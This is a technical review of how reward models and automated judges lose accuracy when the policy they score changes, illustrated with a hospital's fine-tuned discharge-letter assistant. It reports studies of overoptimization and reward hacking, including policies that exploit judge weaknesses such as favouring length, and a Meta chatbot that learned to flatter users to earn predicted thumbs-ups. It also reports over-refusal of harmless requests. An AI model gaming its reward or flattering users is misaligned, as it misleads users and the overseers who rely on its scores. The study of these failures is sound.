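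Thinking Machines Lab describes the original policy as an "unhackable" reward model. A policy that fully maximizes this reward behaves like the original, whereas one that maximizes an ordinary reward model's score may end up with any behavior that the model scores too highly. But the average reward is just the KL penalty with the original policy as reference and no score to offset it, so applying it to discharge letters would erase what the hospital taught. Protecting the new skill therefore depends on the choice of prompts, and Thinking Machines Lab used general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

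Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, protect the skill by using two teachers. The original policy teaches the responses to harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned policy teaches the task. Despite the title, the published algorithm draws its examples from a fixed dataset instead of having the policy write them. The researchers had mixed 1,500 harmful examples into Llama 2's training on database queries, after which the model answered 62% of harmful prompts. The repair reduced this to 2.4%, and accuracy on the queries rose from 0.61 to 0.63.

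That result depends on the prompt format. When a user switched the repaired model to a plainer format, harmful answers rose to 19.7%. The original Llama 2's rate in that format was 18.6%, so the distillation had again copied the original policy's weakness along with its strengths. RESTA did far worse in some cases where the format used for the repair differed from the one used to cause the damage. In one, 67% of answers remained harmful and accuracy on the queries fell to 0.08.

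If the original policy is unavailable, a copy of the current one can sometimes replace it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a frozen copy additional safety context and uses that copy to score the policy's own answers. Compared with training on fixed examples, this improved the balance of safety and reasoning by almost nine points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by about five and a half for a smaller one. However, the method's updates concentrate near the start of the answer, where Bach and colleagues think safety training is already too concentrated.

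### New behaviour, and the graders of old behaviour

The original policy is a good guide only where people still want what it did. It can't show whether a discharge letter should give a full drug list or a list of changes, because it never wrote discharge letters. It may also be wrong about safety. A clinician treating an overdose needs to know what dose of a drug is lethal, but a general assistant might refuse to answer. If the hospital's fine-tuning removed that refusal, a successful repair would bring it back, and this would be scored as an improvement on the benchmark.

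The benchmarks also depend on automatic graders. Bhardwaj and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade RESTA's answers and left out those that its content filter stopped it from grading. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three models, and that vote matched human labels on 84% of 200 responses. Even with that much disagreement, a fall from 33% to 12% is convincing, but a difference between 0.5% and 2% may come from the graders.

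Repair also changes how answers look, for instance by adding apologies. A grader that has learned to associate apologies with refusals could pass an answer that apologizes and then complies. Such a grader would be out of date too, and the hospital could check for this by having clinicians label a couple of hundred of the repaired assistant's answers and comparing their labels with the grader's.

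## How much accuracy a reward model loses when the policy changes

An old reward model is as easy to test with a few hundred labels from clinicians as a safety grader is. Researchers have published several such tests. In most of them, the policy changed because its developer kept training it or because someone used the reward model with a different language model. There is less evidence on fine-tuning by outsiders, and it is less direct.

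### Three months of a Meta chatbot

People can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used iterated RLHF to build 15 successive versions of the language model behind these characters, starting from Llama 3.1. Before training each new version, Meta added annotators' comparisons from conversations with the latest version to its existing data and retrained its reward model on all of it.

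The annotators made "static" comparisons by reading an existing conversation and judging candidates for its last reply, and "interactive" comparisons by chatting with a character themselves and judging its replies turn by turn. The table gives the reward model's pairwise accuracy on four batches of static comparisons from late 2024.

| Latest batch in the training data | Tested on 23 Sept. | Tested on 18 Oct. | Tested on 18 Nov. | Tested on 29 Dec. |
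|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model lost 15 points of accuracy on the next batch, dated 25 days later. Its accuracy on interactive comparisons fell from 60.8% to between 50.0% and 51.3%, which is about chance. Retraining restored the lost accuracy. Accuracy on the December batch rose from 61.9% with the November reward model to 74.2% with the December one, and accuracy on interactive comparisons rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. Accuracy on the older batches held steady.

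These are the most detailed published figures on a stale reward model in a working product, but the changing policy may not explain all of the loss. The September reward model's accuracy had already fallen to 57.2% in October and then stayed level, at 57.5% in December. If the changing policy were the only cause, accuracy should have declined gradually as training moved the policy further away. The batches also seem to have differed from one another, and Nie and colleagues suggest that each one captures its own preference patterns.

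Memorization would produce the same pattern. If a reward model was trained on some of the pairs in its own batch that were later used to test it, the 72.5% is too high and the 15-point loss is exaggerated. The team kept the conversations for another test, a comparison of successive policies, completely separate from the training data, but does not say that it did so for the accuracy figures above. There is some reason to suspect memorization, because in a separate experiment the team split a set of comparisons from user traffic into training and test portions, and reward models trained on the first portion agreed with single annotators on only about 60% of the second. That is much closer to the 57% for unseen batches than to the 72.5%. However, the experiment used a different and perhaps smaller set of pairs, and the labels behind the main figures may have been cleaner.

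Users' conversations also changed between batches, and Meta added image generation to the product after its launch. The company kept its annotation guidelines broadly consistent but revised the specific questions as new failures appeared. The replies in a pair came from a pool of several models, or from a model following experts' instructions for rewriting a reply, so a batch doesn't represent a single policy.

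Training may also have removed the differences that the reward model had learned to score. Meta's annotators always recorded whether a reply refused a harmless request, and on user traffic such refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% across the versions. A reward model that had learned to score refusals lower would rank many early pairs correctly, but that would not help it rank pairs in which neither reply is a refusal. The hospital's fine-tuning could have the opposite effect and bring back unsafe answers that the developer had trained away. The old reward model may rank pairs with those answers well but be close to useless at picking the clearer of two letters.

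The hospital's loss could be larger or smaller than Meta's. It should be smaller because the hospital, unlike Meta, did not train its assistant towards high scores. The reward model scored Meta's twelfth version more favourably than users did. But the hospital also gave its assistant a new task, which could make its loss larger, while Meta's product remained a social chatbot throughout.

### Responses from an unfamiliar language model

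In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a reward model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and various versions of Llama and Mistral. Human assessors then compared pairs of responses from SaluteDevices' own language model, which the company wanted to align. The reward model agreed with the assessors on 56% of the pairs.

There is no earlier figure to compare that one with, but there is for a second reward model from the same project. Kutalev and Markoff sorted their data into ten types of task, such as summarization and translation, and labelled each type by its own criteria. They also balanced the data so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one. The results below are averaged over the ten types.

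| | Test pairs from the same dataset | Pairs from the company's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 80% | 66% |
| Shorter response is better | 67% | 46% |

With equal weight on both rows, accuracy fell from 73% to 56%. The drop in the lower row, where the shorter translation was better, is more worrying: accuracy fell from 78% to 37%, so the reward model was wrong more often than right. On unfamiliar responses, it mostly rewarded length, even though its training data did not favor longer responses overall.

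Part of the drop in accuracy may come from harder pairs. A dataset built from many models can pair a response from GPT-4 with one from a much weaker model, which makes the difference easy to see. Two responses from the same model tend to be closer in quality. For the same reason, a reward model's score on a public benchmark may not hold for pairs of letters written by a hospital's own assistant.

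Milder changes reduce accuracy less. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which replacing some words of each response with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, while translating the prompts into other languages lowered it only to 70.3%. Random words damage a response, though, which is different from having another model write it. The survey also cites a direct test on another policy's responses, in which implicit reward models, the kind that DPO produces, lost up to 7% of their accuracy and did worse than ordinary ones.

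A reward model seems to lose more accuracy when the subject of the responses changes than when only their wording does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, an ordinary reward model trained on mathematics ranked 97.9% of familiar pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 91.8% when only the surface form changed and 56.3% when the subject changed. Discharge letters are a new subject for the developer's reward model.

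A recent experiment shows that a judge can also remain almost as accurate when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. The researchers calibrated it on answers from four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, then froze it and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, by reinforcement learning. They compared its estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 responses in each run. The judge's average score never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat as the policy changed.

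The flat calibration gap is good evidence that not every frozen judge decays, but it comes from questions with a definite right answer. It also doesn't measure the judge's pairwise accuracy. If 40% of a policy's answers are correct, a judge that scores every answer 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on average but can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Scoring the data that people fine-tune on

*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a situation closer to the hospital's. The team fine-tuned Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 on harmless datasets covering medicine, Python programming, science and Singaporean culture. After the medical training, the share of harmful questions that Llama 3 answered unsafely rose from 4.4% to 15.3%. The team then had another language model rewrite the medical answers as structured lists with the same content. When they trained Llama 3 on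 the rewritten answers instead, it answered 4.5% of the harmful questions unsafely.

Five openly available reward models scored both versions of every answer. The table gives the share of answers for which each model scored the rewritten version higher.

| Reward model | Medical answers | Python answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 | 92% | 97% |
| Skywork-Gemma | 40% | 19% |
| Skywork-Llama | 37% | 39% |
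| QRM | 22% | 12% |
| URM | 14% | 8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are unreliable, because most of them preferred the version that does more damage to safety. This is an odd standard, since people who compare two medical answers judge which answer is better and can't tell which would make safer training data. They could reasonably prefer a paragraph to a list.

The disagreement is informative all the same, and nobody needs labels to use it. On the medical data, InternLM2 preferred the rewritten version of 92.4% of answers, and URM preferred the original version of 85.8%. The two must therefore contradict each other on at least 78% of the pairs. Whenever they do, exactly one of them is right. Even if both are right about all the other pairs, their average accuracy is at most

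(0.78 × 1 + 0.22 × 2) / 2 = 0.61.

So whatever people prefer, the average accuracy of these two reward models on this test is at most 61%. On the Python data, the same calculation gives 56%. It doesn't show which model is less accurate, and one could be very accurate while the other is very inaccurate. Close agreement would also be weak evidence that the models are accurate, because both can make the same mistakes. But a hospital that can borrow a second reward model could run this comparison on its assistant's letters in an afternoon, and a result like this one would be a reason to pay for labels.

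The reward models were still somewhat useful on medical text. For each of the five, Llama 3 was safer after fine-tuning on the 4,000 medical items that the reward model scored highest than after fine-tuning on the 4,000 it scored lowest.

All these scores are for the fine-tuning data rather than the fine-tuned model's outputs. The outputs probably resemble the data, because the model learns to imitate it, but they will also contain mistakes that the data does not. Li and colleagues advise using the reward model from the language model's own post-training because it shaped the language model's preferences, though their experiments didn't include such a reward model. For the hospital, this would be the developer's reward model, and the hospital's fine-tuning may have changed those preferences since.

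### Process reward models, where the right score changes too

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, usually in mathematics. In many such models, the score for an unfinished solution estimates the probability that the policy will reach the right answer from there. Each training label is the share of successes when a policy completes the same unfinished solution several times, say 16. That share depends on which policy finishes the solution, since a strong policy might succeed 14 times and a weak one 6 times from the same point.

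Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two ways in which such a score can be wrong. Let c be a problem with the steps written so far, and r(c) the reward model's score. Let q₁(c) be the chance of success for the policy that produced the training labels, and q₂(c) the chance for the policy now in use. Then

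r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)].

More or better training data can shrink the left bracket, which is the reward model's own error. The right bracket is the difference between the policies, and data from the first policy can't change it. In the example above, q₁ is 0.875 and q₂ is 0.375. If the reward model gives 0.85, its own error is −0.025, but its score is 0.475 too high for the weaker policy. With no error of its own, it would be 0.5 too high.

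Qiao and colleagues observed this with models that read images as well as text. When a policy with 2 billion parameters finished the solutions, the scores were too high on problems like those in the training data, and more so on unfamiliar ones. To correct this, they train several scoring heads on the same data and average their scores, giving more weight to heads that seem reliable for the problem at hand. They then multiply each head's weight by e^(−r/β), where r is the head's score, so that lower scores count more. With β at 0.2, two equally reliable heads that score 0.9 and 0.5 give a combined score of 0.55 instead of 0.7.

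Choosing the best of 16 answers this way gave an average accuracy of 56.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a standard process reward model. A modest gain is to be expected, because all the heads learn from the first policy's success rates. If they all predict 0.9, the weighted average is also 0.9, however weak the new policy is. The method can therefore correct for the difference between policies only where the heads disagree.

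Favouring low scores also assumes that the new policy is the weaker one. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse, using reward models trained on one policy's solutions to choose among a stronger policy's answers. The gains were smaller than when the policies matched. They attribute this to the reward model giving a low score to any step from which the weaker policy tends to fail, even if the stronger one would succeed. Even so, one strong policy's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 66.2% without help to 70.4% when the reward model picked from eight of its answers. Picking from 64 answers was no better than picking from eight.

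Some transfers went worse in Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025). *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* used several process reward models to guide two policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through mathematics problems. With some of the reward models, guided search on the Llama policy did worse than taking its most common answer. The team attributes this to the mismatch between the policy being guided and the policies whose solutions the reward models were trained on. In one case they examined, a reward model trained on relatively short solutions gave high scores to short, wrong answers. But the reward models that worked well had also learned from other policies' solutions, and some trained on data from Qwen's mathematics models guided the Llama policy successfully. Knowing that there is a mismatch is therefore not enough to predict how well a process reward model will do.

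Unfamiliar problems may reduce a reward model's accuracy more than an unfamiliar policy does. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish unfamiliar questions from unfamiliar steps, which arise because models solve problems differently. For example, GPT-4o tends to reason its way through a problem that a large Qwen model solves with equations. The researchers showed their reward model similar examples before it judged each step. Its average score for finding the first error in a solution was 59.9 without examples, 63.0 with similar steps, 65.0 with similar questions and 65.8 with both. The benefits overlap, since similar steps added 3.1 points on their own but only 0.8 once the reward model had seen similar questions.

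Very little of this loss applies to discharge letters. An ordinary reward model scores a finished letter, whose quality doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The right-hand bracket in the equation is then zero, leaving only the reward model's own error. A poor result for a process reward model therefore doesn't predict a poor result for the hospital's reward model. The equation does apply if the hospital's assistant works through a diagnosis step by step and the reward model estimates whether it will reach the correct one.

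### What 400 comparisons can detect

Given how widely these results vary, the hospital would do better to measure its own loss than to borrow a figure. Its assistant writes two letters for each of 400 patients, and clinicians pick the better one without seeing the reward model's scores. If the reward model agrees with them on a share p of n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

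With p at 73% and n at 400, the margin is 4.4 points. At three minutes a pair, the labels take 20 hours of clinicians' time. A fall to 57%, like the one in Meta's static comparisons, would be easy to detect. Even if the earlier accuracy also came from only 400 pairs, the margin on the difference would be about 6.5 points, against a fall of 16. Smaller losses take many more pairs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 68%, the hospital would need about 1,300 pairs before the change and 1,300 after. These figures assume the pairs are independent, so ten pairs about one patient give less information than ten pairs about ten patients.

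A low result could be due to the fine-tuning, the different prompts or the different judges. The hospital can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

| Set of pairs | Responses from | Prompts | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original policy | Developer's | Developer's labellers |
| B | Original policy | Developer's | Clinicians |
| C | Original policy | Hospital's | Clinicians |
| D | Modified policy | Hospital's | Clinicians |

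The developer should already have an accuracy figure for set A, from pairs that it kept out of training. A fall in accuracy from A to B comes from the change of judges, a fall from B to C from the new prompts, and a fall from C to D from the fine-tuning. If the hospital can collect only two sets, comparing C and D isolates the effect of the fine-tuning. However, the modified policy's two letters may be more alike than the original policy's, which would lower accuracy by making the choices harder, even if the reward model scores each letter as accurately as before.

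Labelling mistakes also make any difference look smaller than it is, and Meta's experiment with held-out pairs from user traffic shows by how much. Three annotators labelled every pair. Nie and colleagues tested each reward model twice, once against one of the three labels picked at random and once on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

| Reward model | Single random label | Unanimous pairs only |
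|---|---|---|
| Before training on these data | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| After training on unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| After training on single random labels | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on unanimous pairs improved the reward model by four points, but the test with single labels showed none of this improvement. Such a test can also fail to show a loss of accuracy.

A simple model explains most of the effect. Suppose each label is right with probability a, and that label errors have nothing to do with the reward model's errors. A reward model whose true accuracy is t will then appear to have an accuracy of

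½ + (2a − 1)(t − ½).

If three in four labels are right, 2a − 1 is one half, so a real fall from 80% to 60% looks like a fall from 65% to 55%. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many pairs. By this calculation, a gain of four points in Meta's case would shrink to about two. The rest of the discrepancy could be due to chance, or to unanimous pairs being easier as well as better labelled.

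The hospital can estimate the shrinkage by having a second clinician label the same 400 pairs. If the two clinicians agree on a share g of the pairs, the shrinkage factor 2a − 1 is roughly √(2g − 1). At the 73% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues found among themselves, the factor is about 0.68. Even a perfect reward model would then appear to be right only 84% of the time, and a measured fall of 10 points would mean a real fall of about 15.

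## Whether a reward model's errors spoil selection and training

Suppose the clinicians' labels show that the old reward model has lost 15 points of accuracy on the hospital's letters. The hospital can't decide from that number alone whether to keep using the reward model. To pick the best of 16 letters, it needs the reward model to rank those letters correctly. But even if the reward model ranks letters correctly, using it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning can improve the letters very little, or improve them for a while and then make them worse.

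### Seventeen reward models and one policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses directly. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response among four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

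The policy was an early version of the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3, with 8 billion parameters and no preference training. It wrote 16 answers to each question in seven sets of tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and each of 113 reward models picked the answers it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak policy, because stronger assistants got more of their 16 answers right and the picks then showed less about the reward models. If the hospital's assistant already writes mostly good letters, the choice of reward model may matter less there too.

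They then trained the same policy by PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version of Tulu 3 trained by DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Training pairs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu 3 | Tulu's, some with Skywork's added | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
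| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu's, some with Skywork's added | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu 3 | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Tulu 3, deliberately bad | Tulu's, with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different tests, so a best-of-16 result can't be compared with a PPO result.)

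The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at picking answers. Training with them added between 0.4 and 2.3 points, while training with the nine in the top row added between 5.4 and 6.6. Among those nine, benchmark accuracy made little difference to training. The reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark brought the policy to 60.2, and one that scored 67.9 brought it to 60.4. The same two differed more in best-of-16 sampling, where they reached 48.0 and 53.8.

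A moderate loss of accuracy might therefore harm the hospital's selection more than its training. But a reward model that is somewhat inaccurate everywhere differs from one that is accurate on the developer's prompts and poor on clinical letters. The PPO figures are also higher than they would otherwise be, because each comes from the best checkpoint of its run. A policy that improved and then collapsed would look the same in this table as one that kept its gains.

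### The base model and the training pairs

The Llama-based reward models differ from the successful ones in their base model, and the Skywork-only ones differ in their training pairs. Some of the runs used identical settings, so the two effects can be compared. Switching the base model from Tulu 3 to Llama 3.1 Instruct lowered the trained policy's result by 3 to 4 points when the reward model was trained on Tulu's pairs, and by 5 to 6 points when it was trained on both Tulu's and Skywork's. Keeping the Tulu base but training on Skywork's pairs instead of Tulu's lowered it by only 1 to 2 points. These are differences between single runs, but the base model clearly mattered more.

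Malik and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to a mismatch between the prompts in the reward model's training data and those used for PPO. But Tulu's dataset is also more than three times as large as the other and includes responses the policy generated, so some of the 1 to 2 points may come from training the reward model on the policy's own outputs.

Meta has evidence that the choice of training prompts matters by itself. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint of their social chatbot twice, once on recent users' conversations and once on conversations with earlier versions. In a test on real users, training on the recent conversations led to 10.6% more engagement among active users. For the hospital, this finding favors training on ward notes, because the assistant will face them in use, but the other finding favors everyday questions, because the developer's reward model learned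 from those.

The base model's effect, the larger one, is more encouraging for the hospital, but how encouraging depends on what counts as the same lineage. Sharing a pre-trained Llama model as an ancestor evidently wasn't enough for Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. But two of the nine successful reward models came from the finished Tulu 3, after its preference training and reinforcement learning, and they trained the early version about as well as the others did.

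The developer probably built its reward model from the original policy or a close relative, and the hospital's assistant descends directly from that policy. Their relationship is therefore more like that between the early and finished Tulu than that between Tulu and Llama Instruct. But if the benefit comes from similar behaviour instead of related weights, it will shrink as the hospital's fine-tuning changes how the assistant writes. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the related models also behaved alike. None of the 17 runs used a policy that outsiders had fine-tuned.

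Using 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its relatives. This bias has little effect on selection when all 16 candidates come from one policy, but in reinforcement learning it could gradually pull the policy towards another model's style. The developer's reward model might likewise pull the hospital's letters back towards the prose of a general assistant.

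They advise reusing the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, not the finished model. For the hospital, that would mean training a new reward model from the fine-tuned assistant, using the developer's old preference pairs and training settings. This would require no new labels, but the developer would have to share the pairs or do the training itself. The new reward model would handle the language of clinical notes and share the policy's lineage. However, its training comparisons would still include few or no discharge letters, and it might inherit the assistant's errors about medicine.

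### Correct rankings with scores too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reward model can pick answers well but train a policy badly. The paper proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, because selection uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them.

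They measure the gaps with reward variance. For one prompt, one policy and one reward model r, it is

variance = average of (r(y) − V)² over the responses y that the policy writes,

where V is the policy's average score. Equivalently, it is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses. Responses that the policy almost never writes barely count, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

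Suppose a reward model scores thorough letters 0.6, adequate ones 0.5 and careless ones −0.5. Clinicians agree with that order but think thorough letters are far better than adequate ones. The original policy wrote many careless letters, and the hospital's fine-tuning stopped this.

| | Thorough (0.6) | Adequate (0.5) | Careless (−0.5) | Average score | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
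| Original policy | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Modified policy | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.52 | 0.0016 |

In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model works equally well for both policies. Each has a 97% chance of writing at least one thorough letter in 16 attempts, and the reward model will give a thorough letter the highest score.

Training, however, can slow down. Razin and colleagues base some of their proofs on a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable logit. With one prompt and no KL penalty, that logit rises at a rate of π(y) · (r(y) − V), so under the original policy the thorough letter's logit starts to rise at 0.2 × 0.58, or 0.116. The reward model learned to tell careless letters from the rest, but the modified policy no longer writes careless letters, so the rate is 0.2 × 0.08, or 0.016, about seven times slower.

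Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models that produce text token by token. The time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × variance^(−1/3),

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. In the example it falls by a factor of 170, so the minimum time grows about 5.5 times. This is a lower bound, and the actual delay may be longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also holds for the increase in true quality, however accurate the reward model is.

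A small gap between scores can limit the final result of training as well as its speed. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and the modified policy as the reference, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a thorough letter by e², or about 7.4. The share of thorough letters then ends at 65%, however long training runs. Multiplying all the scores by ten would weaken the penalty relative to the scores but also amplify the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards didn't change the pattern of their results.

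### Reward models trained on other policies' outputs

One of their experiments comes close to testing a stale reward model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and built five reward models from it. A larger reward model supplied the labels and stood in for true quality. For some prompts the training pairs came from the policy, and for the rest they came from other language models. The five reward models differed in the share of prompts whose pairs came from the policy. Three of the five show the pattern.

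| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 100% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.555 | 0.314 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 64.0% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | 63.0% | 75.8% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained on none of the policy's own pairs would have looked best on an ordinary benchmark, but it was the least accurate of the five on the outputs it had to judge, and it separated their scores least. All five had the same base model, so lineage can't explain the difference. The result also supports the idea that Tulu's pairs were useful partly because the policy had written some of them.

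After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from about half a dozen reward models, including one that the researchers built to rank every pair correctly but with tiny gaps between scores. The policy improved significantly more slowly with that one than with less accurate reward models. Even the reward model that defined true quality produced slower gains at first than some of the models that imitated it, because its scores were closer together. With longer training, the gains from the imitations levelled off sooner, and true quality could fall with them.

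A reward model with high variance can still mislead training. Razin and colleagues also trained several Pythia and Llama policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one policy to another. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised the scores it gave the most, but it was inaccurate and true quality didn't rise to match. Methods such as MetaRM risk the same result because they spread out the scores of new outputs without checking that the order is right.

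The hospital can measure reward variance without labels by sampling several letters per patient and scoring them. Nie and colleagues similarly used the spread of scores to choose training prompts for Meta's chatbot. They had found that choosing prompts with low average scores over-represented role-play and romance fourfold, because longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality. The spread of scores was a better guide to difficulty. With a stale reward model, though, a wide spread may only mean that the scores depend heavily on something irrelevant, such as length.

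Low variance might also explain why the Llama-based reward models worked so well for selecting Tulu's answers but so poorly for training it. A simple test would be to compare the spread of their scores with the spread of the Tulu-based reward models' scores.

### True quality against distance

If the scores are far enough apart to train the policy, the next problem is how far to train it before overoptimization sets in. Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that true quality rises and then falls as the policy moves further from its starting point.

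The curve explains part of the difference between selection and training, because the two move the policy very different distances. Best-of-N sampling can't go beyond a KL divergence of

log N − (N − 1)/N

from the policy, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only 5.9 for 1,000. It can choose only among responses that the policy writes anyway. Reinforcement learning has no such limit.

Ordinary RLHF starts close to the reward model's training pairs, but the hospital starts from the modified policy, which is already some way from them. The hospital's curve would probably rise less steeply, because the reward model ranks the modified policy's outputs less accurately. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula, d(a − b·d), the initial slope is a, and the gain peaks at a²/(4b), at a distance of a/(2b). If staleness halved a and left b unchanged, the gain would peak at half the distance and be a quarter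 as large. This is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to ordinary RLHF, but it suggests that a training length that was safe for the original policy may be too long for the modified one.

### The most accurate judges and the best-trained policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* traces such curves for policies that write short stories. The researchers measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter language model they had trained on Reddit users' votes, which agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its verdicts on stories written by people. During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a frozen judge picked one, and the policy was trained on that choice with DPO. Because the judges had been trained only on human stories, they were judging unfamiliar outputs from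 the first step.

The policy mentioned earlier learned from a judge that reasons before giving a verdict, and the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two judges' ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared. The researchers used the Elo scale from chess, on which a fall of about 300 points means the later policy would lose to the earlier one in about 85% of the reference judge's comparisons.

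By step 460, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same type was slightly ahead of the trained judge's policy. This is weak evidence for leaving a judge untrained, because the trained judge's policy had led by 577 to 414 ten steps earlier. The fall from the peak is far larger than that fluctuation. For judges that answered directly without reasoning, training the judge helped throughout, and policies peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one.

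A judge's accuracy on human stories poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct ones at every size. Yet policies trained with direct judges reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, and they lost an average of 60 points between peak and finish, compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. In a separate test of a reasoning judge saved at several stages of its training, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

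The researchers suggest three possible explanations for this but didn't establish which was responsible. The accuracy figures come from human stories, while the training depends on verdicts about the policy's stories. Two judges with the same number of errors can also push a policy in different directions if they make them on different pairs. And a judge rewarded only for its final verdicts may have learned reasoning that suited the human stories but failed on others.

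Part of the explanation may be that the reference judge favors the same kinds of stories as the direct judges, since it also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, Qwen3. A larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of training and chose those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a direct judge's policy at its peak began with the same line. A reader who saw several of them would probably rate that policy lower than the reference judge did.

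The decline under reasoning judges came sooner for larger policies. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the largest policy (8 billion) reached its highest rating around step 130 and the 4-billion policy around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of training. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though these runs don't prove it. A hospital that fine-tunes a newer, stronger assistant but keeps an old, small reward model would have reason to check the results often, starting early in training.

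### The twelfth version of Meta's chatbot

Overoptimization also affected Meta's chatbot. Before releasing a new version, Meta calculated how often its reward models preferred the new version's replies to the old version's. Successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of these comparisons, but version 12 won 70.7% on one measure and 43.7% on another. When Meta tested version 12 on real users for a week, engagement depth (the amount of activity among users who engaged at all) fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth (roughly how regularly people used the chatbot) was almost unchanged. Version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%.

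Nie and colleagues describe the two measures inconsistently. The main text calls them win rates on two sets of conversations, one from the public and one from internal testers, but a figure caption calls them the outputs of reward models trained on those two sources. Either way, a large gain on one source came with a loss on the other, and Meta concluded that it had overfitted the policy to the public conversations used to train its reward model.

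Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two measures, as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. The limit is a rule of thumb drawn largely from one failure, and it wasn't the only change. After version 12, Meta stopped using predicted user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where replies tend to be flattering, so a policy could raise the predicted chance of a thumbs-up by flattering users.

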